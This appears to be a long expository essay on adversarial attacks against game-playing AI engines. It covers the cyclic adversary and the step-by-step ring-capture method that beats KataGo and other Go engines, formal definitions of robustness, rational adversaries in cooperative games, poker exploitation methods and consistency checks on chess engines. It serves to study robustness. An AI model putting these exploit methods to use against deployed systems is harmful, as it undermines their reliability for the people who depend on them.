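Wang and colleagues estimated that training the cyclic adversary took 14% of the computation used to train the KataGo network it attacked, while Tseng and colleagues later estimated 10%. Both groups count 2,223 GPU-days for the adversary, but they estimate KataGo's training at 15,881 and 21,681 GPU-days respectively.

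The network's training began with a private run, which volunteers then continued on their own computers. The private run used 6,730 GPU-days and produced 1,229 million rows of training data, each recording a position from a game. The volunteers brought the total to 2,899 million rows, but nobody measured how much computing time they used.

Wang and colleagues assumed that a volunteer's row cost the same on average as a row from the private run, about 5.5 GPU-days per million:

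2,899 × 5.47 ≈ 15,860 GPU-days

They said that this was a lower bound, because the volunteers used larger networks and more search. Tseng and colleagues tried to estimate how much more the later rows cost. They left out the first 38.5 days of the private run, when small networks were producing cheap data, which raised the figure to about 7.2 GPU-days per million rows. They then added 25% for the volunteers' heavier search, making it about 9.0:

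6,730 + (2,899 − 1,229) × 8.96 ≈ 21,690 GPU-days

The small differences from the published totals come from rounding. The 10% figure is probably more accurate, though it depends on the rough assumption that compute rises in proportion to search.

The adversary needed only part of its training to achieve most of its success. After 750 GPU-days it already won 65% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits, and after 1,206 GPU-days it won 94%. The remaining thousand or so GPU-days raised this only to 95.7%, but during that time the adversary was training against victims that used far more search.

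### Against other engines

The cyclic adversary also won some games against engines it had never trained on. It beat Leela Zero, another open-source engine that learned by self-play, in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%). The researchers expected both engines to be superhuman at the settings used, with up to 40,000 visits for Leela Zero and 80,000 for ELF OpenGo.

These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such engines. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so they kept making moves it did not expect. A program that loses to beginners would normally have no chance against either engine, so even these few wins suggest that both share KataGo's weakness.

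### A human learns the attack

Stronger evidence that the weakness is shared came from Pelrine's own games. He studied the adversary's game records and then attacked several engines without any help from a computer. His method had three steps:

1. Build a small group and get the engine to surround it, so that the engine's stones form a ring.
2. Surround the ring from outside.
3. Make the capture certain before the engine defends.

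He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

On KGS, an online Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot that was the strongest available there at the time and had no connection with the researchers. *Human games*, another page on the project's website, reports that he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits each, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits.

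Pelrine then beat JBXKata005 after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones, which are extra stones placed on the board before the game begins. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with nine extra stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine. In the nine-stone game, the bot's stones formed a ring around Pelrine's small group from the start, and his encirclement of that ring had many gaps. The bot could easily have saved the ring by making a living shape or capturing key stones, but it did neither and resigned after losing it.

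Since then, other people have used cyclic attacks against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. Tseng and colleagues add Golaxy to the list. FineArt and Golaxy are closed-source, so outsiders cannot run their networks on arbitrary positions. The attack still works on them because it doesn't require an exact sequence of moves or any access beyond playing the engine. A person can learn it in games against an open engine and use it elsewhere.

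### Amateurs beat the adversary

Tony Wang, the lead researcher and a novice at Go, played both adversaries himself. He beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. *Human games* records that he beat the pass adversary by 253.5 and 314.5 points on a 361-point board.

The researchers also put the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month, where anyone could play it. It played more than 2,300 games and was ranked at about 17 kyu, the level of a novice. So a program that beats KataGo in more than 95% of games loses to people KataGo would beat easily. The spinning-top evidence had suggested that such non-transitive loops should be rare among strong players.

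The test was somewhat unfair to the adversary because its search modeled its human opponents as KataGo without search, and so predicted the wrong replies. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, because the attack transfers poorly even to some other KataGo networks.

### What happens inside the network

A ring can change KataGo's judgement even when it makes almost no difference to the game. Wang and colleagues showed this with pairs of almost identical positions. In one pair, recolouring a single stone broke the ring but left the best move and the safety of every group unchanged, and changed the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

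The researchers then compared the network's internal activity on the two positions of each pair. KataGo's network processes the board in layers, and each layer produces 256 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each point on the board. The two positions produced similar activity in the earlier layers, but at layer 26, roughly two thirds of the way through, two or three channels differed strongly across the entire board.

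The same channels also differed in a simple position that the researchers had built by hand and, more faintly, in a position where the ring was safe from capture. They did not stand out in a control pair, where the ring was already broken in both positions and the changed stone made no difference to it. This suggests that the channels respond to complete rings and not to any small change on the board. The channels also differed between the original network and a later KataGo network, which had trained on some ring positions, when both were given the same board.

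This evidence shows where the network's activity changes, but not what causes the mistake. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network counts a ring's liberties several times, which would make the ring look safer than it is. The comparison doesn't test that idea directly and covers only a handful of positions. The original and later networks also begin to differ noticeably around layer 21, so the channels in layer 26 may only be passing on an earlier error.

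## What counts as a successful exploit?

For almost any Go engine there is a strategy that beats it, so a loss is not a finding in itself. Perfect play always favours the same colour, so a perfect opponent wins every game in which the engine plays the other colour. When the engine plays the favoured colour, a perfect opponent wins once the engine makes a single mistake that gives up its winning position. No program can look far enough ahead in Go to avoid all such mistakes, so Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weaknesses. Researchers have used several criteria for what a successful exploit must show beyond a loss.

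### Criteria for an exploit

Win rate alone doesn't distinguish an exploit from stronger play. Tseng and colleagues retrained KataGo to resist cyclic attacks, which made it somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits per move, the retrained engine lost 59% of its games to an adversary that used 600 visits, and 66% to the KataGo network it was retrained from, which also used 4,096. Ranking opponents by win rate alone would make the older network the better exploit, although it was just the stronger Go player.

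Wang and colleagues therefore also tracked how much computation the adversary used in training and in play, because an attacker could otherwise "succeed" by training KataGo for longer or letting it search more deeply than the victim. In Tseng and colleagues' example, the older KataGo had used 77% as much training computation as the retrained engine, and the adversary had used 26%.

Such percentages depend on how much of the adversary's training is counted. Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go engine built on a vision transformer, a different network design from KataGo's, using 563 GPU-days. They then adapted Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary to it, and the adapted version won 78% of its games against the new engine at 65,536 visits. Its training took 2,632 GPU-days in total, or 467% of what the engine took. But 2,223 of those days went into the original adversary, so an attacker who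 already had it would need only the other 409, or 73%.

Limiting the attacker's search rules out wins that come from looking further ahead. The cyclic adversary easily meets this criterion, since it used 600 visits while its victim used up to 10 million. The pass adversary does not, because it also used 600 visits but its victim did not search at all. The adversary's network takes about 48 times less arithmetic to run than KataGo's, but 600 evaluations still take as much arithmetic as 12 or 13 of KataGo's, not counting the adversary's queries to KataGo's own network.

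Wang and colleagues also wanted their adversary to be part of a non-transitive loop, in which it beats KataGo, KataGo beats some ordinary player, and that player beats the adversary. Such a loop means the adversary is not simply a stronger player than KataGo. They note that a more efficient training method might one day produce a better engine than KataGo with a fraction of the compute, which could be an important result, but they would hesitate to call it an attack.

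A loop is good evidence of an exploit, but an exploit can exist without one. If someone added the cyclic attack to KataGo's own repertoire, the combined program would beat both KataGo and the amateurs who beat the adversary. There would be no loop, but the program's extra wins against KataGo would come from the same weakness.

The attacker should also win through legal moves in a game that could really happen. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that made no real difference to who was winning. With two added stones, they could make KataGo, using 50 playouts per move, choose a losing move in 58% of a set of AlphaGo Zero self-play games. They reason that a human can take over a game from any legal position, so an engine should be able to do so too.

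Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network takes the recent moves as input along with the board, so an added stone looks like a poor move that KataGo chose a turn earlier. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could win more easily, for example by making it resign. The mistakes that Lan and colleagues found are real, but an opponent who controls only one colour may be unable to cause them.

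Finally, an exploit is more convincing if a person can repeat it, as Kellin Pelrine did with the cyclic attack. But this test is better for judging how far an exploit can spread than whether it counts as one, because a weakness that only a program can use is still a weakness.

### Three definitions of robustness

Tseng and colleagues take the defender's side and define three ways in which an engine can be robust. In their definition of human robustness, an omniscient observer picks some of the decisions that a system S has to make in an environment E and hands them to a human with ordinary skill in the field. S is human-robust in E if there is no choice of decisions for which the human, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally produce a substantially better outcome than S would alone.

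The definition uses an observer because a human deciding when to step in would need to anticipate the system's failures, and one who already knew how the game had gone would have too much information. "Ordinary skill" is a term from patent law, and a stricter version could use professionals or world champions instead. "Consistently" excludes lucky guesses. In Go, a substantially better outcome means a win instead of a loss, though a stricter standard could also count an improvement of more than, say, five points.

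The word "intentionally" excludes people who do the right thing for the wrong reason. Some Go beginners rush to capture stones that the opponent can no longer save, which wastes moves but can remove stones that an attacker needs. KataGo's early networks seem to escape the cyclic adversary in the same way.

The definition specifies an environment, E, because no machine could satisfy it in every possible environment. For example, Tseng and colleagues imagine a far stronger opponent that always beats S but resigns as soon as it detects that it is playing a human. For Go, they define E as the opponents that someone could train with gray-box access and a reasonable amount of computation.

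This definition allows for the fact that every engine has losing lines. KataGo can still be human-robust if a perfect opponent beats it through mistakes that no human could have avoided. But none of the engines Tseng and colleagues tested met even the weakest version of the standard. Against most of their cyclic attacks, an amateur could capture the small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring.

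Lan and colleagues use a similar test, in which a much weaker player, such as a human amateur, must be able to recognise the engine's mistake. They exclude positions where the right move is so brilliant that the engine hardly considers it, because a losing choice there still looks reasonable to amateurs. But recognising a mistake is easier than avoiding it, so in this respect their test counts more errors as failures.

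Training-compute robustness measures how much computation an attacker needs. Let π be an engine's strategy, and let I be the fixed amount of computation it uses to choose each move. The p-level training-compute robustness of π is the smallest amount of computation that can train an adversary to beat π in at least a share 1 − p of games, while the adversary also uses no more than I per move. In symbols, with 𝒯 as the set of possible training methods and C(t) as the computation that method t uses:

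R_p(π) = min over t in 𝒯 of C(t), subject to win rate ≥ 1 − p and computation per move ≤ I

At the 50% level, the adversary has to win half its games. At the 5% level, it has to win 95%.

Researchers can only bound the minimum computation needed to train a good enough adversary from above. If one training run produces such an adversary, the minimum is at most what that run used. Showing that the minimum is no lower is intractable, because it would require ruling out every attack algorithm and choice of settings that uses less computation. At the 50% win rate, a simple upper bound is the computation used to train π, because π wins half of its games against a copy of itself. If the attacker can read π's weights, the minimum at that level is zero, because copying them takes no training.

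Wang and colleagues' results against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits show how a training run produces several bounds. The last column uses Tseng and colleagues' estimate of KataGo's training.

| Adversary's training | Win rate | Level p of the bound | Share of KataGo's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 GPU-days | 65% | 35% | 3.5% |
| 1,206 GPU-days | 94% | 6% | 5.6% |
| 2,223 GPU-days | 95.7% | 4.3% | 10.3% |

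An adversary that wins 65% of its games also satisfies the 50% level, so the first row lowers the bound at that level from 100% of KataGo's training to 3.5%. An attack that needs less training could lower any of these figures, but no result can raise them.

Inference-compute robustness is an engine's ability to correct its mistakes by searching longer. Tseng and colleagues define it, for a given adversary, as the rate at which the engine's win rate rises as it uses more computation per move, and they use the slowest rate across a set of adversaries as an overall measure. For comparison, they play the engine against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. The engine lacks this robustness if extra search helps it much less against an adversary than against the copy.

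By a rough calculation, extra search helped the original KataGo much less against the cyclic adversary than it would against a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues estimated that going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds about 834 Elo points to an older KataGo network. At that rate, a 50-fold increase in search would raise an engine's win rate against a fixed copy of itself from 50% to about 99%. Against the cyclic adversary, increasing KataGo's search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 visits to 10 million, raised its win rate only from 3% to 28%. The Elo figure is an extrapolation, but a modest error in it would not explain so large a gap.

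An engine can do well by one definition and badly by another. One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries was trained with 5% of the computation that had gone into the retrained KataGo, and it won 81% of its games against that engine at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. The retrained KataGo recovers well against this adversary with more search, but at 512 visits it still takes little computation to exploit and makes mistakes that an amateur would avoid.

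### A win that depends on the scoring rule

Lan and colleagues argue that the pass adversary loses to KataGo by realistic standards. They write that Tromp–Taylor scoring should usually come after the players have captured all the dead stones.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on and was configured to use. When human players disagree at the end of a game about which stones are dead, they play on or ask a referee. KataGo's rules have no such stage because they all score the board automatically. KataGo's developer told the researchers that the rules in their experiments made up a few percent of its training data, or closer to 10% or 20% ignoring small differences that should not matter here, such as how the rules treat repeated positions.

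The reply establishes that KataGo lost the games, but whether the loss matters depends on where someone uses the engine. A server that scores finished boards automatically would record a loss, while two people at a board would not. Human robustness also depends on the scoring a player expects. An ordinary player who knew that the board would be scored as it stood would capture the loose stones before passing, but one who expected the usual human agreement would pass, as KataGo did. Since KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as an input, it seems fair to compare it with the player who knows them.

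The objection does not apply to the cyclic attack, because a captured ring comes off the board under any rules. The researchers' decision to block the pass attack and train again was valuable because the first adversary alone would have given them only a disputed win against an engine that did not search.

### A weak player that wins 3.5% of its games

The cyclic adversary won 5 of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, or about one win for every 27 losses. That is a failure if a successful exploit has to win reliably.

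Elo ratings show why the result is still remarkable. If one player wins a share w of its games against another, the implied gap between their ratings is

D = 400 × log₁₀((1 − w) / w)

For w = 0.035, this gives

D = 400 × log₁₀(0.965 / 0.035) ≈ 576

Wang and colleagues estimated ELF OpenGo's rating at 80,000 visits, on the scale where the best human had 3,845. An early version had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, so they assumed that it was at least 400 points above the best human. They added 150 points for the final version, which makes 4,395 or more. If the adversary were an ordinary player facing ELF OpenGo at that strength, its own rating would be about

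4,395 − 576 = 3,819

That is 26 points below the best human player in the world. But against people, the adversary plays like a novice.

KataGo without search, which plays like a weak professional, is 1,657 Elo points below ELF OpenGo and should win about one game in 14,000 against it, while the adversary won about one in 28.

Because there were only five wins, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 1% to 8%, which corresponds to a rating gap of roughly 420 to 770 points. ELF OpenGo's rating also rests partly on an assumption. But even at the unfavourable end of both estimates, the rating implied by the wins is far above a novice's, so general skill can't explain them. This supports the idea of a shared weakness.

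The same 3.5% win rate from a strong conventional engine would show only that the engine was a few hundred rating points weaker. A low win rate is stronger evidence of an exploit when the player does badly against everyone else, which is why the loop with human amateurs is so important to the case.

Tseng and colleagues report a similar result for their vision-transformer engine. Without further training, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the engine at 512 visits. This is weaker evidence because, by their estimate, the engine needs about 32,768 visits to reach top human level.

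### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one. He had a two-stone handicap in each game, meaning he started with two black stones on the board. Lantz, in *go lives*, describes this as roughly one extra move at the start, which is a large advantage between very strong players. The Korea Times reports that Shin began the deciding game with an estimated lead of 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning.

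KataGo had 20 seconds for each move, while Shin had five hours and then 30 seconds a move. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) also reports that KataGo had to stop computing during Shin's turns. These limits probably did not weaken it much, because it could reportedly consider 26,000 variations per move, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. If these are visits, that is about 200 times the number above which Wang and colleagues judged an older KataGo network to be superhuman.

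Some of what Shin did resembles an attack on one particular opponent. He spent months studying KataGo and practised against similar engines. In an interview with Seoul Shinmun (*AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다*, 2026), he said he had played defensively to take advantage of KataGo playing only the moves it rates best. He told reporters after the match that KataGo is "too perfect" and avoids desperate risks even when it is behind.

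His description fits KataGo, which rarely sets a trap that its own search would refute. A human professional 18 points behind would look for complications that the opponent might misjudge. Shin planned to avoid them. Before the match, he put his chances below 10% if a game turned into a fight and at 60–70% or more if it reached the late stages, as 류 (2026) reported in *인공지능 잡으러 신공지능이 간다…신진서 “2승 이상 거두고 싶다”*.

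The games themselves look much more like strong play with a head start. IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* describes how Shin lost the first game after a mistake in the lower right corner, although his estimated chance of winning had passed 99%. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. Since he started about 18.5 points ahead, KataGo gained roughly 14 points on him in one of its losses and 7 in the other:

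18.5 − 4.5 = 14

18.5 − 11.5 = 7

KataGo outplayed Shin even in the games it lost. When the cyclic attack works, KataGo is winning by a large margin and then loses dozens of stones at once. Press accounts of the Shin match describe a long memorised opening, a fight in the centre and careful defence of territory, but none mentions a captured ring or a blunder an amateur would have avoided. There is no non-transitive loop either, because Shin is the strongest human player and does not claim to be stronger than KataGo. He told Seoul Shinmun that beating such an engine without a handicap would be impossible even if all of humanity made it a goal.

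Pelrine beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine extra stones, while Shin needed two extra stones himself. Pelrine's wins therefore could not have come from superior general play. His method might not have worked in 2026, because engines have since trained on ring positions.

Shin's result is also a small sample. Two wins in three games are compatible with a long-run win rate anywhere from 9% to 99%, and he said after the match that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. The 99% estimate at the start comes from software and does not describe a human's chances. Before the organisers invited him, he had never won a practice game with two stones or lost one with three, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’*. According to that July report, he started to win some games once he prepared seriously, but in the August interview he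 said that he had not beaten even weaker versions of KataGo with two stones while preparing.

The match was not a successful exploit by the criteria above. Shin chose a plan that suited his opponent, but his own strength and the handicap explain most of the result. He could test whether the plan depended on a quirk of KataGo's by using it against an equally strong engine that takes more risks when behind.

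### Games in which both players can lose

All of these criteria rest on the assumption that hurting the victim is the same as winning. This assumption fails in cooperative games, as the coin-collecting experiment in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* showed. The paper calls the adversary's refusal to collect coins self-sabotage, meaning behaviour that goes against an agent's own interests in the original game.

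A driving game, adapted from an example in the paper, shows the problem. Two cars approach each other on a narrow road, and both drivers receive the score in the table.

| Adversary's choice | Victim keeps left | Victim keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps right | 0 | 1 |
| Blocks the road | −1 | −1 |

An adversary trained to minimize the victim's score will always block the road. The victim can't learn anything useful because it scores −1 whatever it does.

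The researchers' remedy is to require that the adversary be rational, in the sense that its strategy must be a best response to at least one possible partner. In symbols, the adversary solves

maximise O(π_adv) subject to π_adv ∈ BR(π′) for some partner strategy π′

Here O is the attacker's objective, such as a low score for the victim, and BR(π′) is the set of best responses to π′. Blocking the road is not a best response to anyone, so the rule excludes it. If the victim always keeps left, the worst a rational adversary can do is keep right, which is the best response to a partner who also keeps right. The victim then scores 0, which is informative because the victim can improve by sometimes keeping right. If it chooses each side half the time, it averages 0.5 against any rational partner.

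Checking every possible partner is impractical, so the researchers developed Rational Policy Gradient, which builds the requirement into training. It adds a third agent, called a manipulator, that serves as the adversary's practice partner. The attack repeats three steps:

1. The adversary practises with the manipulator and adjusts its strategy to raise their score. It never receives a reward for hurting anyone.
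2. The updated adversary plays with the victim, and the attacker records how badly the victim does.
3. The manipulator changes its own play so that the adversary's next round of practice will lead it towards strategies that work badly with the victim.

Let θ be the adversary's settings and m the manipulator's, with U as the score in practice and α and β as the sizes of the adjustments. The two updates are

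θ′ = θ + α × ∇_θ U(θ, m)

m ← m + β × ∇_m O(θ′)

The manipulator influences O only through θ′, which depends on how the manipulator played during practice. Its update must therefore account for how a change in its play would alter what the adversary learns. The adversary also practises a little with the victim, so that it doesn't fail merely because the victim's behaviour is unfamiliar. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and keep the adversary.

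The method was tested on Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. An agent trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the adversary. The agent had learned to expect both cooks to walk clockwise around the kitchen, but the adversary walked anticlockwise. A person could reasonably do the same, so the low score points to a real weakness.

The results on the coin game were less uniform. An agent trained by self-play earned 0.98 in training and still earned 0.96 against the rational adversary. A second version of the attack searched for partners with whom another trained agent did well and the victim did badly, which cut the victim's reward to 0.16. An agent that had trained against rational adversaries scored 0.84 against this second version. The ordinary attack left every agent with zero, so its results did not distinguish these two.

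Like the test for human robustness, this second version depends on whether another player would have done better in the victim's place. In Go, the rationality requirement makes no difference, because the most damaging adversary is by definition a best response to the victim and therefore already meets it.

The requirement is still fairly loose in cooperative games, because a strategy passes if it is the best response to any conceivable partner, including one nobody would ever meet. A developer who finds a weakness this way has to judge whether a real partner is likely to trigger it.

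## What do other ways of searching find?

Nobody can compute a best response to a Go engine, so Wang and colleagues could not tell how much of KataGo's exploitability their adversaries had uncovered. Timbers and colleagues ran a similar attack in games small enough to compute the best response exactly. Other researchers searched for single positions that an engine misjudges, without training an adversary. Go players had also noticed some of these mistakes while using the engines.

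### Approximate best response

Timbers and colleagues built an attack called ISMCTS-BR that predicts the opponent's moves from the opponent's own strategy, as A-MCTS does, but also handles games with hidden information, such as poker. In poker, each pass through the search starts by dealing the opponent a possible hand, drawn from the exact probabilities implied by the opponent's strategy and its actions so far. For example, if the opponent raises with every strong hand and few weak ones, a raise makes a strong hand more likely. Go has no hidden information, so the search skips this step.

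Timbers and colleagues checked the method by measuring what share of an exact best response's winnings it collected. Against opponents that played at random, it collected 98% in Leduc poker, 95% to 97% in three versions of Goofspiel (a card game based on bidding), and 96% to 99% on small maps of the board game Scotland Yard. It collected 90% in limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes whose two-player version has about 10¹⁴ decision points.

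They also tested the attack against poker players that always fold, always call, always raise, or mix calls and raises equally. In limit hold'em, the attack collected between 89% and 100% of the maximum. Its worst result was 77%, against the player that always raises in no-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet. That figure may be too low, because the researchers had only an upper bound on the maximum there.

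All of these opponents play the same way whatever cards they hold, so the results are good evidence that the attack can exploit an obvious weakness almost fully, but weaker evidence that it would find a rare flaw in a strong player.

A strong player was the next target. As Wang and colleagues report, the attack won 90% of its Go games against DeepMind's own replica of AlphaZero playing without search, and 65% when the replica used 800 visits per move. If the attacker played each colour equally often, these win rates put the replica's exploitability at no less than

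2 × 0.90 − 1 = 0.80 without search

2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30 with 800 visits

Wang and colleagues estimate that the replica with 800 visits plays at least as well as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman, so this result is less clearly a win over a superhuman engine than their win against KataGo. Still, a separate team attacking a different engine also found an opponent that self-play had not prepared the engine for.

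Each experiment used about 128 of Google's specialised AI chips to play games and four more to train the network. The attacker also needs to query the victim's strategy, though Timbers and colleagues note that it could use a trained substitute instead, or query the victim repeatedly if the victim reveals only its chosen action. A poor substitute weakens the attack, but whatever the attack wins from the real victim is still a valid lower bound on exploitability.

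However, the bound may be far too low, and the result doesn't show by how much. In games with hidden information, the method also works only if the list of what the opponent might be holding fits in memory.

### Local best response in poker

Before learned attacks, *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, which looks only a short way ahead and needs no training. It works out which cards the opponent is likely to hold, then picks the action that would earn the most under a simple assumption about the rest of the hand, usually that both players will only check or call until the end.

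An invented example shows the calculation. Suppose a bot starts with a strong hand half the time and a weak one half the time, and that it bets with every strong hand and 80% of its weak ones. After a bet, the chance that it holds a weak hand is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 4/9

Suppose the pot held 6 chips before the bet, the bet was 6 chips, and the attacker's hand beats the weak hands but loses to the strong ones. Calling costs 6 chips to win 12, so on average it earns

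4/9 × 12 − 5/9 × 6 = 2 chips

The bot bluffs too often, so the attacker calls and wins 2 chips on average each time this situation comes up. Folding would earn nothing.

The method requires the bot to report, within minutes, what it would do with every hand it could hold in a given situation. Lisý and Bowling applied it to bots for no-limit hold'em, including the second- and third-best performers in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. All of them were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. Such a player loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand, half a big blind (the larger of two forced bets) in one seat and a whole one in the other. Bots that used card abstraction, which treats groups of similar hands as identical, lost more than 3 big blinds per hand against a worst-case opponent.

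These bots had done well against other programs, so their average and worst-case performance differed greatly. Their failure also differs from KataGo's. Poker bots of that period typically aimed at an equilibrium, which nobody can exploit, but the full game has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so they solved a simplified version. Bots that kept every hand distinct could consider only a few bet sizes, which opponents could also exploit. Lisý and Bowling concluded that closely approximating an equilibrium in the full game would take a substantial change of approach. Their results describe bots from 2016 and may not hold for later ones.

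The method's rule of thumb is also its weak point. Timbers and colleagues compared both attacks with an exact best response in limit hold'em. The table gives the winnings per hand in thousandths of a big blind, summed over the two seats.

| Opponent | Exact best response | ISMCTS-BR | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,330 | 2,270 | 2,310 |
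| Plays at random | 8,800 | 7,960 | 5,690 |

Local best response does slightly better against the player that always calls, because its rule of thumb is exactly right there. It misses about a third of the winnings against the random player. Against a player that mixes calls and raises in no-limit hold'em, ISMCTS-BR won 47.9 big blinds per hand, while the best published result for local best response was 24.4.

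The result of local best response also depends on which bet sizes it may consider. Timbers and colleagues cite tests against a single fixed strategy in which the attacker won from 496 to 3,763 thousandths of a big blind per hand, depending on the bet sizes allowed. In another group's experiment, the result ranged from a loss of 867 to a win of 46. In such a case, most choices of bet sizes would make an exploitable bot look safe.

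The method has no obvious counterpart in Go. Poker players can guess the value of a hand by assuming the betting stops, but no equally simple rule gives the value of a half-finished Go position.

### Adversarial board positions

Lan and colleagues did not play against the engine at all. Their search for positions in which one or two harmless extra stones mislead the engine needs a judge, which they call the examiner. For this they used KataGo with 800 playouts per move. The search runs as follows:

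1. Start at the last position of a recorded game and work backwards.
2. At each position, list the meaningless moves. A move is meaningless if the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning changes by no more than 0.1 compared with passing, and if the point already clearly belongs to one player.
3. Add one meaningless stone, or one of each colour.
4. Keep the new position if the examiner's estimate has barely changed but the target engine now misjudges the chance of winning by at least 0.5, or picks a move that lowers it by at least 0.5.

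A game offers about 600,000 such positions, and running the examiner on each would take too long. A short inequality avoids most of that work. Let V be the examiner's estimate and v the target's, with s as the original position and s′ as the altered one. For a misjudged position, a success requires

|v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5 and |V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1

and therefore

|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

The examiner has already computed V(s), so one quick run of the target on s′ is enough to rule it out if it fails this test. For example, if V(s) is 0.9 and the target gives 0.7 for s′, the gap is only 0.2 and the search skips it. Lan and colleagues found that this check discards more than 99% of the candidates. The whole search was usually over 100 times faster than brute force.

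By adding up to two stones, the attack made four engines (KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI) choose a losing move in 92% to 97% of the games when they played without search. Search helped the engines resist the attack, as the results for KataGo on 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games show.

| KataGo's playouts per move | Games with a position whose winner it misjudges | Games with a position where it picks a losing move |
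|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

Lan and colleagues' abstract gives 58% for losing moves at 50 playouts, the figure in the other column. The two columns differ by two games out of 19.

They describe engines with 50 playouts as superhuman. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is weaker than the best humans until somewhere beyond 128 visits, so this attack may not have been tested against a superhuman engine. The attack also needs much more computation when the target searches more. For each game, it used about 870 examiner runs against the bare network and 41,700 against KataGo with 50 playouts, which took roughly 0.7 million and 38 million network evaluations respectively.

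Because one engine was judging another, Lan and colleagues checked 100 of the results with three amateur players. The amateurs quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of the cases, and accepted the rest after more thought and discussion. They recognised all of the target's moves as mistakes when it was a network playing without search, but only 70% when it used search, because those errors were subtler.

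Lan and colleagues noticed that the networks rely too much on the last move. This partly supports Wang and colleagues' objection that the attacker gives the engine's network an unrealistic history by choosing the engine's moves. When Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's policy over the real move order and a reshuffled one, the attack's success rate against the bare network fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone, but only from 100% to 89% with two. A misleading history therefore seems to explain some of the mistakes, though the averaged policy still gave half its weight to the original order.

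Lan and colleagues expect an engine to cope with any legal position, so they propose using the ones where it fails as a benchmark or as training data. They concede that they could not steer an engine into these positions during a game, and suggest that someone might train an opponent that starts from the blind spots they found. This limitation matters more than the success rates to someone who wants to know whether an opponent can beat an engine. It matters less to someone who uses KataGo to analyse other people's games, because KataGo did not choose the moves that led to those positions either.

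Lan and colleagues also used the method on NoGo, a variant of Go in which capturing is illegal, and found such positions in half of 20 games on a 9×9 board. An older search program without a neural network could identify the mistakes, although it had lost all 1,000 of its games against the target.

People can also look for weaknesses by building positions by hand. Wang and colleagues constructed one in which Black has several separate groups and can win by connecting them. Whenever White plays between two groups, Black joins those two, and otherwise Black joins any other pair. Eventually Black's stones surround a large white group. A human can follow this rule easily, but KataGo, playing both sides, lost as Black 40% of the time. The researchers conjecture that KataGo has difficulty because it must follow the plan over many moves without a mistake.

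### Consistency checks on chess engines

Each method so far needs a source of correct answers, such as the final result of a game or a stronger engine. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) introduces a test that doesn't need one. The test compares an engine's evaluations of two positions that must have the same value under the rules of chess. If the evaluations differ, at least one is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

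They used four checks:

- **Forced moves.** When a player has only one legal move, the position before it and the position after it must have the same value.
- **Board transformations.** If there are no pawns and no one can castle, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- **Position mirroring.** If White gets Black's pieces and Black gets White's, with everything else adjusted to match, the player to move has the same chances.
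- **Recommended moves.** Playing the engine's own best move should leave its evaluation about the same, because the evaluation already assumes best play.

The main target was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. It searched 400 nodes (positions in its tree) for each evaluation, a setting that Fluri and colleagues regard as superhuman. Evaluations range from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The table gives the share of tested positions where two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

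| Check | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
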